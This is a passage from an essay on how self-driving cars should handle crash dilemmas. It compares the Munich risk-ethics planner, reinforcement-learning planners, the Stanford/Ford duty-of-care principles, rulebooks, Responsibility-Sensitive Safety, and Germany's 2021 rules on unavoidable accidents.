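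The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The evidence for the finding about risk therefore comes largely from the planner's own estimates.

Geisslinger later ran the terms separately. The planner that followed only the worst-off term produced the highest risks for every group, including values above 0.3 for other road users, probably because it accepts a higher chance of collision to make the worst possible collision slightly milder. The scenarios are much harder than normal driving. The winning entries in a 2023 competition on CommonRoad solved only 36 per cent of the problems in its first phase and 50 per cent in its second. The results can be used to rank planners, but not to estimate how dangerous a planner would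 be on a real road.

### Who sets the weights

The Munich team published the planner's code but did not prescribe values for the weights or R_max. They think these values should come from a social consensus, and accept that countries or even individuals might choose different ones.

To find a first set of weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions about pairs of unnamed people. In one example, option A gives one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other safe. Option B gives the first person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1. The total risk is 0.48 either way. A respondent who chooses A cares more about avoiding the worst harm, while one who chooses B cares more about equality. An algorithm then searched for the three weights that best fitted each respondent's nine answers.

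The average weights of the 247 participants were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst-off and 11.7 per cent for equal treatment. The formula could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. This is good evidence that the three principles capture how these people think, but the participants were mostly young German men recruited through social media. They also disagreed widely, particularly about the worst-off.

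In the RISK version, these weights still send the car into the truck. They would change the car's path if a barrier blocked the way to the truck and collisions were uncertain but always fatal, so that the worst-off term was the same on both remaining paths. The car would then go straight with equal weights but turn left towards the single pedestrian with the survey's weights, because the other terms add up to 0.103 on the left and 0.105 straight ahead. A difference that small could easily reverse with another sample of volunteers.

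Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked about ordinary driving instead. Participants in Germany saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could place it at any of 99 positions across the lane. Moving it closer to one side made a collision there more likely, and the overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle. Any collision would kill everyone involved. The number of people in the other cars varied from one to five.

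On average, participants moved the car from the middle towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. With five passengers on one side and one on the other, the car's position shifted by roughly nine positions compared with one passenger on each side. Participants accepted a higher chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely, and did so about as much when they imagined riding in the self-driving car. They gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, even though the two were equally vulnerable in this survey.

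This contrasts with the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people preferred to own a car that always protected them. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they face a small risk than when they face certain death. That seems plausible, though people give up nothing by accepting a hypothetical risk. The sample also became less representative, because only 1,807 of 4,104 people passed the two comprehension questions. A manufacturer would also have trouble following the result, because a car can't count the people inside other vehicles.

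### Should people who cause a danger bear more of it?

Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* makes the clearest case for the responsibility term. In one example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't brake in time and can either hit them or swerve into Sven, who is walking on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks swerving would be wrong, even though it would endanger one person instead of three, because the students created the danger and Sven did nothing to invite it.

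In a second case, three marathon runners jump over a barrier into traffic because misleading signs sent them off a closed course. Like the students, they caused the danger, but they had no way of knowing it. Here Kauppinen would have the driver swerve and endanger the one pedestrian.

The cases differ in moral responsibility, which for Kauppinen requires that a person could have known of the risk, could have avoided it without unreasonable burden, and acted voluntarily. Someone who meets these conditions is liable, meaning that the driver does not wrong them by directing the danger towards them. The reasoning is that an innocent person shouldn't have to suffer for a risk someone else took. Liability isn't punishment, though, and the students don't deserve to be hit.

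Suppose the four pedestrians in the RISK version had run into the road as recklessly as the students. Kauppinen's rule would presumably have the car brake without swerving, since sparing them means endangering someone less responsible. The Munich planner is more gradual. With equal weights, it would still hit the truck if their *r* were 0.5 but go straight if it were above 0.6, so its choice depends on a number that nobody has justified.

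The planner also couldn't tell the students from the marathon runners, because both groups left the area they could legally reach. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* concedes a similar difficulty in telling a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. Kauppinen concludes that present cars can't make such judgements and that human drivers, who often can, might need to take over in crowded places. That would probably mean more crashes overall. Until cars can judge why someone stepped into the road, a low *r* seems safer than a high one, because a mistake would shift danger onto a person who did nothing wrong.

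Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to the person using the car. If a well-maintained car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or crash into a ravine, the user is slightly liable because they chose to use a machine that can kill. The car should therefore put more of the risk on its user, perhaps through a random draw that endangers the user four times out of five. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin have argued that such users are merely unlucky, because they did nothing different from everyone else who uses a self-driving car. Kauppinen replies that this shows they aren't to blame, but that who should carry the risk is a separate question. The reply works for someone driving to lunch but is weaker for a passenger who has no other way to get to work, since the argument requires that the user had a reasonable alternative.

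### Planning from every road user's point of view

The Munich planner predicts what other road users will do, but it does not consider how well they can predict the car. For example, a driver may not know that a self-driving car is overtaking through their blind spot, even if the car's own path is certain. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, published in February 2026, presents a planner that estimates the risk from each road user's point of view, including how uncertain that person is about the car's next move.

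The paper criticises the Munich planner for assuming that risk is the same from both sides. This criticism is fair about uncertainty but less fair about severity, because the Munich harm formula already gives the pedestrian a much larger change in speed than the car.

The test used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 on a US highway. Each scenario ran seven times. One run used the egoistic planner, which counts only the car's own risk. The altruistic and collective planners had three runs each, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car.

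Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk cost, because it exposed its own car to a lot of risk without consistently making others much safer.

The collective planner sometimes drove assertively. In one merging scene, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to merge behind them when they couldn't. At the T-junctions, its car travelled about as far on average as the egoistic planner's, 52 metres, while the altruistic planner's car travelled between 46 and 51.

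The percentages depend on some strong assumptions. There are hardly any models of how other people see a self-driving car, so the researchers set the uncertainty levels by hand. The other vehicles also never reacted to the car. The percentages refer to risk as the planner calculates it, not to injuries. Still, the result supports the Munich finding that a car can make other people noticeably safer with a modest increase in risk to its passengers.

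### When a trained network does the driving

Both of these planners score their options while driving. A trained neural network may instead turn a description of the traffic into a target speed and position without scoring options. In that case, developers have to build in an ethical rule during training.

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) do this with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They trained their system, EthicAR, in a simulator that replays traffic from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in six US cities. The network picks a sideways position, a speed and a planning time of up to two seconds, and conventional software turns these into a smooth path.

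Progress and a steady speed earn small rewards, and jerky driving costs points. Larger amounts depend on how a trip ends:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −10 |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 |
| Leaving the road | −15 |

Ethical risk is a separate quantity that training has to keep below a limit. Li and Okhrin calculate it with the Munich terms for total risk, equal treatment and the worst-off, without responsibility. A selfish version counts only the risk to the car. In simplified form, training maximises

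reward − λ × (expected risk cost − limit)

When the risk cost is above the limit, the training procedure raises λ, so risky driving is penalised more heavily. When the risk cost is below the limit, the procedure lowers λ. This avoids having to choose a fixed weight for risk relative to progress, but someone still has to choose the limit.

Dangerous moments are so rare in normal traffic that a network could learn almost nothing from them. EthicAR therefore stores its experiences and repeats those whose reward or risk it predicted badly. Errors in predicting risk make up between one sixth and five sixths of the weighting that decides what to repeat, depending on which prediction is further off. Li and Okhrin report that the system lowered ethical risk compared with their baseline methods while maintaining its driving performance.

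However, the explicit formula is only part of this system's ethics. The reward table penalises leaving the road as heavily as hitting a pedestrian, and subtracts the same 15 points however badly the pedestrian is hurt. The limit applies to an expected total over time, so a network can satisfy it and still behave badly in a particular scene. The network also receives data on at most eight other vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists, so one of the five pedestrians in the RISK version would be missing from its input.

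Other designs are trained on human judgements instead of a written ethical formula. For *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on pairs of outcomes in 200 scenarios set just before a collision. They fitted a reward model to these preferences and trained a driving network to score well on it. One version aims to minimise casualties. Another, which they call Kantian, keeps the car on its course, so it would drive into the four pedestrians in the CERTAIN version. Many Kantians would probably object to that label, since Kant's ethics contains no general duty to stay on course.

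### What an outsider would need

As with Leben's algorithm, an inspector could recheck a decision from a record of every trajectory the planner considered. For the Munich planner, the record must list each person's collision probability and harm separately, along with the weights, γ, R_max and *r*. The inspector should also vary the scene, for example by adding people who are in no danger, to see whether this changes the car's choice.

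To check the collision probabilities, an inspector would have to compare the predicted movements of road users with where they went, separately for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Counting crashes is not enough, because cars act to avoid them. If a car's log contains 10,000 situations with an estimated collision probability of 1 per cent, about 100 should have ended in a collision, but the real count will be lower even if the estimates were right. The network that makes the predictions is as opaque as any other, even though the formula that uses them is public.

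A trained driving network like EthicAR has no list of rejected trajectories and no weights that anyone could read as moral priorities. To check it, an outside inspector would need the exact version installed in the car, the rewards and risk limit used in its training, and enough access to run it in thousands of new scenes. If it broke a stated limit in none of 3,000 randomly chosen scenes, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that it breaks that limit in fewer than about one scene in a thousand. That confidence would apply only to traffic like that in the test, and the inspector would have to start over after any retraining.

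The inspector can use the Munich formula to check the network even though the network doesn't calculate it while driving. For each test scene, the inspector can generate alternative trajectories, score them with the formula, and measure how much worse the network's choice was than the best one available. If the excess risk falls mainly on cyclists, the network is favouring its passengers or other vehicles, regardless of what its training was meant to achieve.

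## Following road users' duties: the Stanford and Ford design and ranked rules

The Munich planner weighs everyone's risk and can give less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger. Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford University, starts instead from the duties that road users owe one another under the law. He developed the idea with engineers at Ford, whose policy is to always follow the law. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview with Gerdes, the team wanted to know whether that policy covers automated driving, and when, if ever, a self-driving car may ethically break a traffic law.

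### What the car owes, and to whom

Drivers in the United States owe other road users a duty of care, which means taking reasonable care not to harm them. Traffic codes spell out part of this duty and court decisions fill in more of it. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, the paper that came out of the Ford work, treat this body of law as a social contract. They argue that a car that keeps to the contract has met its ethical obligations too, and they turn it into four principles:

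- The car keeps its duty of care to each road user, and may not breach the duty it owes one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or soften an imminent collision, if no lawful manoeuvre would work, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and the car breaches no duty to anyone else.
- Otherwise it obeys every clear traffic rule, including speed limits that human drivers routinely ignore.
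- Where the law uses vague words such as "practicable", the car may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

The second principle follows the defence of necessity, which Contissa and colleagues wanted to make available to passengers. Florida's jury instructions require, among other things, that the danger was real and imminent, the driver had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. A Texas appeals court has also found that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane.

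On its face, Florida's last condition would let a driver cause a small harm to prevent a large one. D'Amato and colleagues adopt a stricter reading, in which the car may never draw an uninvolved person into the conflict, so the planner only has to check whether a path leads to a collision. The law allows this reading but doesn't require it.

### Three distances around the car

To make the principles usable, D'Amato and colleagues draw three zones around the car. The outermost is for ride comfort, and the car can respond smoothly to anything beyond it. The middle zone is the duty of care envelope, the smallest distance from another road user that still counts as reasonable care. This distance depends on speed, road surface and the type of road user. The innermost is the collision envelope, the car's outline plus a margin for sensor error.

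Someone who breaches the duty of care envelope, or is about to, becomes the "imminent hazard". If the planner also predicts a collision, it works down a list and takes the first option available:

1. Avoid the collision, keep the full distance from everyone and obey the traffic code.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but come closer to the imminent hazard than the duty of care normally allows.
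3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, while keeping the full distance from everyone else and returning to lawful driving or a safe state by the end of the planned path.
4. If the collision is unavoidable, brake and steer to soften it, still keeping the full distance from everyone else.

In the Stanford and Ford example, a pedestrian suddenly steps into the car's lane on a road with a double yellow line. Braking alone would not prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line, passes the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

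### Duties as constraints, traffic rules as costs

A planner can handle a duty as a limit or as a price. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare costs to consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, and constraints to deontological ethics, which judges it by rules and duties. They begin with a cost for steering:

J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the intended path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

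The weights C₁ and C₂ set how closely the car follows its path and how smoothly it steers. Avoiding collisions is a constraint, so the planner can't choose a smoother path if it leads to a crash.

Constraints can conflict, and then no path satisfies them all. Engineers therefore add a slack variable, which lets the planner break a constraint but adds a very large penalty when it does. For a double line, the penalty could be C₃ × (metres over the line). In a dilemma, the planner is again weighing penalties against each other, and the car's choice depends on how large someone made each one.

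Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that meets an obstacle blocking its lane. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there. When crossing the centre line in a passing zone carried a low penalty, the car went round on the left. Where the oncoming lane was too hazardous, it could use the shoulder. Thornton, Gerdes and two colleagues used the same approach in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017). In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), Thornton tested different versions of the controller in a real vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. Thornton also built a speed controller for pedestrian crossings, which slows the car according to the estimated probability that a pedestrian will cross.

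Gerdes's view of traffic law changed between the two designs. In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton pointed out that people treat many traffic rules as guidelines, and suggested that cars should weigh them as costs to avoid holding up traffic. The 2022 principles require strict obedience unless a collision is imminent. One reason is democratic, since lawmakers can change how cars drive by changing the traffic code if the cars obey it.

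A parked van differs from a pedestrian who steps out because the car can stop behind the van, so necessity doesn't apply. If the local code lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked van as an obstruction and go round it when the way is clear. If the code has no such exception, the car has to wait, and D'Amato and colleagues would have the developer ask regulators to change the rule.

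### Rulebooks

Gerdes and Thornton also proposed three ranked rules for collisions, in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first is that the car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The second is that it should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The third is that it should not hit any other object, unless avoiding it would break one of the first two rules. To apply these rules, the planner only has to recognise what kind of object is in front of the car, without predicting injuries.

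In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) defined such rankings precisely for the cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. If the car has to break a rule, the planner uses the score to break it as little as possible.

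The ranking can be partial, meaning that some pairs of rules are not ranked against each other. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that B breaks more badly than A.

In an invented example, a van sticks out into the car's lane. Avoiding a collision ranks above the other two rules, neither of which outranks the other.

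| Trajectory | Impact speed (m/s) | Metres short of a 1 m gap | Metres over the double line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake too late and hit the van | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C: cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Both B and C beat A, because A breaks the top rule. The rulebook doesn't rank B against C, since each is better on one of the unranked rules. The car takes C if a designer ranks the gap above the line, and B if the line ranks higher. Censi and colleagues saw the same change when they used two different rankings to plan a path past a stationary vehicle. They consider an incomplete ranking useful because a regulator can fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers.

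With a ranking, designers don't have to decide how many metres over the line are worth one metre of extra space. But a tiny difference on the top rule can then outweigh large differences on the others. Suppose the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, which is 0.0010 for B and 0.0011 for C. B would win, however much better C did on the other two rules. A designer could ignore small differences, but would then have to decide how small a difference in risk to ignore, which is the kind of trade-off the ranking was meant to avoid.

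Ranked rules can also take account of fault. Censi and colleagues split the rule against collisions in two and ranked avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that someone else causes. To test this, they fed a planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at 3.5 metres per second squared at most, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. With the split rule, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

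With only those two rules, the car would accept a deadly crash caused by someone else to avoid a scrape that was its own fault. A fuller rulebook can prevent this by ranking human safety above fault, as the same paper's sample hierarchy for a robotaxi does. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They wanted public debate and national regulation, rather than engineers, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. By 2022, D'Amato and colleagues were describing rulebooks as the approach of Motional, the joint venture of Aptiv and Hyundai that took over nuTonomy's work in 2020.

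### A formula for the safe gap

A rulebook that ranks collisions by fault needs a definition of fault, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS formalises five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

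For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time and must then brake at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest braking it has to expect from the car in front. The first three terms give the distance the rear car may need to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

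Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

If *B* were 6 instead of 8, the gap would shrink to 32 metres. If the rear car had to expect the front car to stop instantly, the gap would grow to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another.

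RSS assigns blame by checking how each car behaved once the gap became unsafe. After its response time, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder, and the front car must not brake harder than *B*. A car that doesn't respond as required is responsible for a crash that follows, regardless of which car hit the other. For example, a car with a green light may pass a waiting pedestrian at normal speed. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it can still stop, but it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for that. This kind of blame does not depend on why the pedestrian stepped out, which was what mattered to Kauppinen in the cases of the students and the marathon runners.

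Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if every road user responds properly and stays within the assumed limits, there are no collisions. They preferred a proof to road testing because showing that a car causes fewer than one death per billion hours of driving would take around 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would mean starting again.

Later work has examined the RSS model itself. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), on the obligations of autonomous vehicles, rewrites RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, so that a computer can derive what its rules imply. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than a way of driving, and considers what a full proof of safety still lacks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs,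 to confirm that the rules prevent collisions between cars travelling along a lane. It then turns the model into code for simulations, with monitors that detect when the simulated cars depart from the model. These results strengthen the case for the formula, but a car that applies it perfectly can still crash if it misjudges the distance ahead.

D'Amato and colleagues note that the RSS gap is considerably larger than the law requires, because it has to guarantee that no collision occurs. A planner that used this gap as the duty of care envelope might therefore rule out an escape route that would have saved someone.

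### The four pedestrians again

The fewest-deaths rule, maximin and Scharding's lottery each give the same answer regardless of how the four pedestrians came to be in the road. Duty-based rules depend on who had the right of way and who is already involved. The next table compares three designs using the RISK version. The rulebook ranks collisions first by fault and then by expected deaths, and we assume that hitting the truck would be the car's fault.

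| How the emergency arose | Ranked collisions (2016) | Stanford and Ford principles (2022) | Rulebook ranked by fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four stepped out in front of the car | Right | Straight | Straight |
| The four had the right of way and the car failed to yield | Right | Straight | Right |
| The four and the single pedestrian all stepped out | Right | Straight or left, with no rule for choosing | Left |

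Gerdes's 2016 ranking always sends the car into the truck, because it treats hitting a vehicle as less serious than hitting a pedestrian. Under his 2022 principles, the truck and its occupants are not part of the conflict, so the car may not hit the truck and instead brakes towards the four pedestrians. This raises expected deaths from 0.3 to 1.0, and the number of pedestrians does not affect the decision.

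The second row is the most awkward for the 2022 principles. Gerdes defends them by saying that the car should resolve a conflict with the person who created the conflict. Here the car created it, but the published requirements still direct the car at the four. D'Amato and colleagues include the car's own failures among the causes of an imminent hazard, and they keep the ban on involving others even in those cases.

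The principles also don't determine a choice in the third row. All five pedestrians are imminent hazards, and the planner treats any collision as harm regardless of its severity, so it has no basis for choosing to hit one person rather than four.

The result in the first row protects the passenger, but the 2022 principles don't always put the passenger first. If a lorry in the wrong lane came towards the car, and the car could avoid it only by hitting a cyclist, a passenger-first car would hit the cyclist, while a car that follows the 2022 principles would brake and collide with the lorry.

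### Has the dilemma disappeared?

The Stanford HAI article presents the approach as "essentially solving" the trolley problem, and D'Amato and colleagues see no need for new laws or "endless philosophical debate". The approach does give an answer in many cases that otherwise look like dilemmas. The car doesn't have to estimate who would survive, people who follow the rules have less to fear from it, and it wouldn't choose to hit someone because they were wearing a helmet.

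Yet a rule that resolves a dilemma also decides who gets hurt, and someone still has to defend the result. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can avoid the child only by passing an oncoming cyclist with a gap of 0.9 metres. If the duty of care envelope requires 1 metre, the car must hit the child, although the cyclist would probably have been unharmed. If the envelope requires 0.8 metres, the car would avoid the child. The width of the envelope balances one person's risk against another's, as a weight does in a cost function, and D'Amato and colleagues don't give a value for it.

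The legal argument is also uncertain. Gerdes expects that a manufacturer would face significant liability if it designed a car to take one life to save five, but Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would excuse a programmer whose car stayed on course and killed several people instead of one. Both are predictions, since courts have rarely, if ever, decided such cases. Some emergencies also involve no breach of duty by anyone, as when a tree falls or the brakes fail, so the principle of leaving the danger with whoever created it gives no guidance.

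### Are trolley cases relevant at all?

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, identifies four arguments that some philosophers make for setting trolley cases aside altogether, and rejects three fully and the fourth in part.

One argument is that such cases will not happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich points out that a car slow enough to choose between victims can usually avoid the dilemma, while a faster car probably lacks the control to carry out a choice. Keeling accepts this for the sake of argument but replies that an idealised case can still be informative, just as the ideal gas law describes many real gases well even though no real gas is ideal.

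Keeling's own example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car could accelerate into the rider, killing the rider but saving the crowd. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do this, but Keeling thinks it is morally permitted to brake instead. The comparison with gases is imperfect, since physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law and nobody can do the same for a moral judgement. But the motorcyclist counterexample doesn't depend on that comparison.

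According to the argument from moral difference, real crashes involve fault, special obligations and above all risk, which trolley cases leave out. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids think that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling replies that a decision under risk still depends on how good or bad each outcome is, as well as how likely it is, and that trolley cases help to settle the first of these. This reply works well for questions such as whether killing is worse than letting die, but less well for fairness between people who share a risk. Scharding's case for a lottery, for example, is much weaker in the RISK version, where nobody faces certain death, so a verdict about certain deaths doesn't simply carry over to cases of risk.

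The third argument is that cars could not follow the answers to trolley cases, because those answers are explicit rules and engineers increasingly rely on trained networks that contain none. Keeling calls this objection decisive against ready-made crash algorithms such as Leben's, which also assume that the car knows everyone's chances of survival. He thinks philosophers should instead explain what makes an action right and work out a design together with engineers and others affected. Keeling may have conceded too much, because the Munich planner calculates an explicit ethical formula at every step, and Li and Okhrin trained a network to follow one.

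The last argument is that society should settle these rules through political compromise rather than moral philosophy, because people disagree about moral principles. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because a majority could support an immoral rule. For example, participants in the Moral Machine experiment preferred to spare high-status people.

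The Stanford and Ford principles depend on the claim that the car may not endanger an uninvolved person to save others. Trolley cases test this kind of claim. Anyone who thinks a bystander may divert the trolley towards one person to save five has a reason to doubt it, and the principles' supporters need to explain what makes the road different.

### What an inspector would have to see

An inspector checking the Stanford and Ford design would need the envelope distances for each type of road user and a record of whom the car classed as an imminent hazard and when. The record should also show which traffic rule the car set aside and why it rejected the lawful paths.

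Much of this can be tested in simulation. A tester can simulate a pedestrian stepping out too close for the car to stop, on a road with a double line. If the other lane is empty, the car should cross the line, whereas a car that always brakes in its lane would not. The tester then adds an oncoming vehicle and moves it further away in small steps until the car starts to cross. The distance at which this happens shows the size of the envelope. Replacing the vehicle with a cyclist shows whether cyclists get the protection the company says they do. Replacing the pedestrian with four in the same space should not change the distance at which the car starts to cross. If it does, the car is counting people, which the principles don't allow.

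A rulebook is easier to read because the inspector can work out the preferred trajectory by hand from the scoring formulas and the ranking. If the ranking is incomplete, the inspector also needs to know how the manufacturer completed it.

RSS lets an outsider recalculate blame from the positions and speeds in a crash log, but the result depends on the chosen limits. Suppose the two cars in the earlier example were 35 metres apart when the front car began to brake. If *B* is set at 8, the gap was already unsafe and the rear car should have been responding, but if *B* is set at 6, the gap was safe. The values have to be public before the car goes on the road, because a company that could set them after a crash could decide who was to blame.

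## Forbidding the weighing of people: the German, European and Chinese rules

The Stanford and Ford engineers started from traffic law written for human drivers, but since 2021 Germany has had a law on which differences between people a self-driving car may consider when it can't avoid hurting someone. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) traces this law to an ethics panel that reported in 2017. A similar rule entered EU law in 2022. The panel's ban on judging people by personal characteristics passed into these laws almost unchanged, but its ban on offsetting victims against one another did not.

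### What the German panel decided

The German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members came from philosophy, law, the social sciences, software development and the car industry, and included a bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

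Rule 9 deals with unavoidable accidents and makes four statements:

- Any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, is strictly prohibited.
- Offsetting victims against one another is also prohibited.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating a mobility risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

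The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. A car that steers towards one person instead of four reduces the number of injuries, but does so by offsetting one victim against four others.

The panel tried to resolve this by considering when the decision is made. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because that would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments. The panel accepted the ruling but thought programming a car was different, because when programmers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the software lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the person it later kills. The panel compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify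 in advance. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a panel member gives the same reason and recalls that the panel debated at length before concluding that reducing casualties can be justified.

The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is hard to meet. The RISK version would meet it if everyone had an equal chance of being any of the six people, because everyone would then be safer if the car hit the truck than if it went straight. But road users have different habits, and a person who walks everywhere would gain more from this rule than one who drives everywhere.

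### Where the members disagreed

The panel refused to conclude from this argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong and held that nobody has a duty to die for others. But it suggested an exception for when several lives are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible. It seemed reasonable to the panel to demand, in those cases, the option in which the fewest people die. The members could not agree on this point and asked for further studies.

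Kirchmair finds these paragraphs confusing and applies the exception to a case that the jurist Josef Kohler devised in 1915. A driver cannot stop and must hit people either ahead, to the left or to the right. It's doubtful whether the people at the sides are "already" in danger, since they are safe unless the driver steers towards them. The same doubt arises in the CERTAIN version. If all six people count as threatened, the car should go left or right and kill one. If only the four pedestrians ahead count, turning left sacrifices an outsider.

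The panel did not define who is involved in creating a risk either. The passenger presumably is, because they chose to travel by car, and the single pedestrian on the left presumably isn't. But anyone crossing a road takes part in traffic, so a broad definition would leave hardly anyone uninvolved. The panel also wrote that the state cannot oblige a car's user to give up their life for others. In the RISK version, hitting the truck gives the passenger a 0.3 chance of dying, and turning left endangers an uninvolved person. Braking straight ahead avoids both objections but has the highest expected number of deaths.

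Some members also doubted whether programmers should make life-and-death decisions at all. The report describes a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or to risk the children's lives. In an automated car, a programmer makes that decision for the driver, in advance and without knowing the situation. Rule 8 therefore states that genuine dilemmas cannot be standardised or programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. Even if that is true, software will still determine what the car does.

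### What reached the Road Traffic Act

The German Act on Autonomous Driving came into force in July 2021. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires an accident-avoidance system that, in Kirchmair's translation, has to do three things:

- avoid and reduce harm
- consider the importance of different legal interests when harm to one of them is unavoidable, with human life ranking highest
- give no further weight to personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable whatever the car does

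The priority for human life follows the panel's Rule 7, which requires the car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The panel knew that following the rule could hurt other people, for example if a car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because current technology could apply it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

Kirchmair points out that the legislators adopted only part of Rule 9. The act does not prohibit offsetting victims, and it doesn't require the car to protect the larger group. Kirchmair suspects that the legislators were cautious because of the disagreement within the panel, German history, and the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the constitution, which most German legal scholars interpret as a ban on offsetting lives.

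A separate decree of June 2022, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, dealt with passengers. A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety before that of others such as pedestrians. In response, the decree set what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule": if a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people, including uninvolved third parties, it may not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its occupants. This is the 2022 wording; lawmakers last amended the decree in May 2026.

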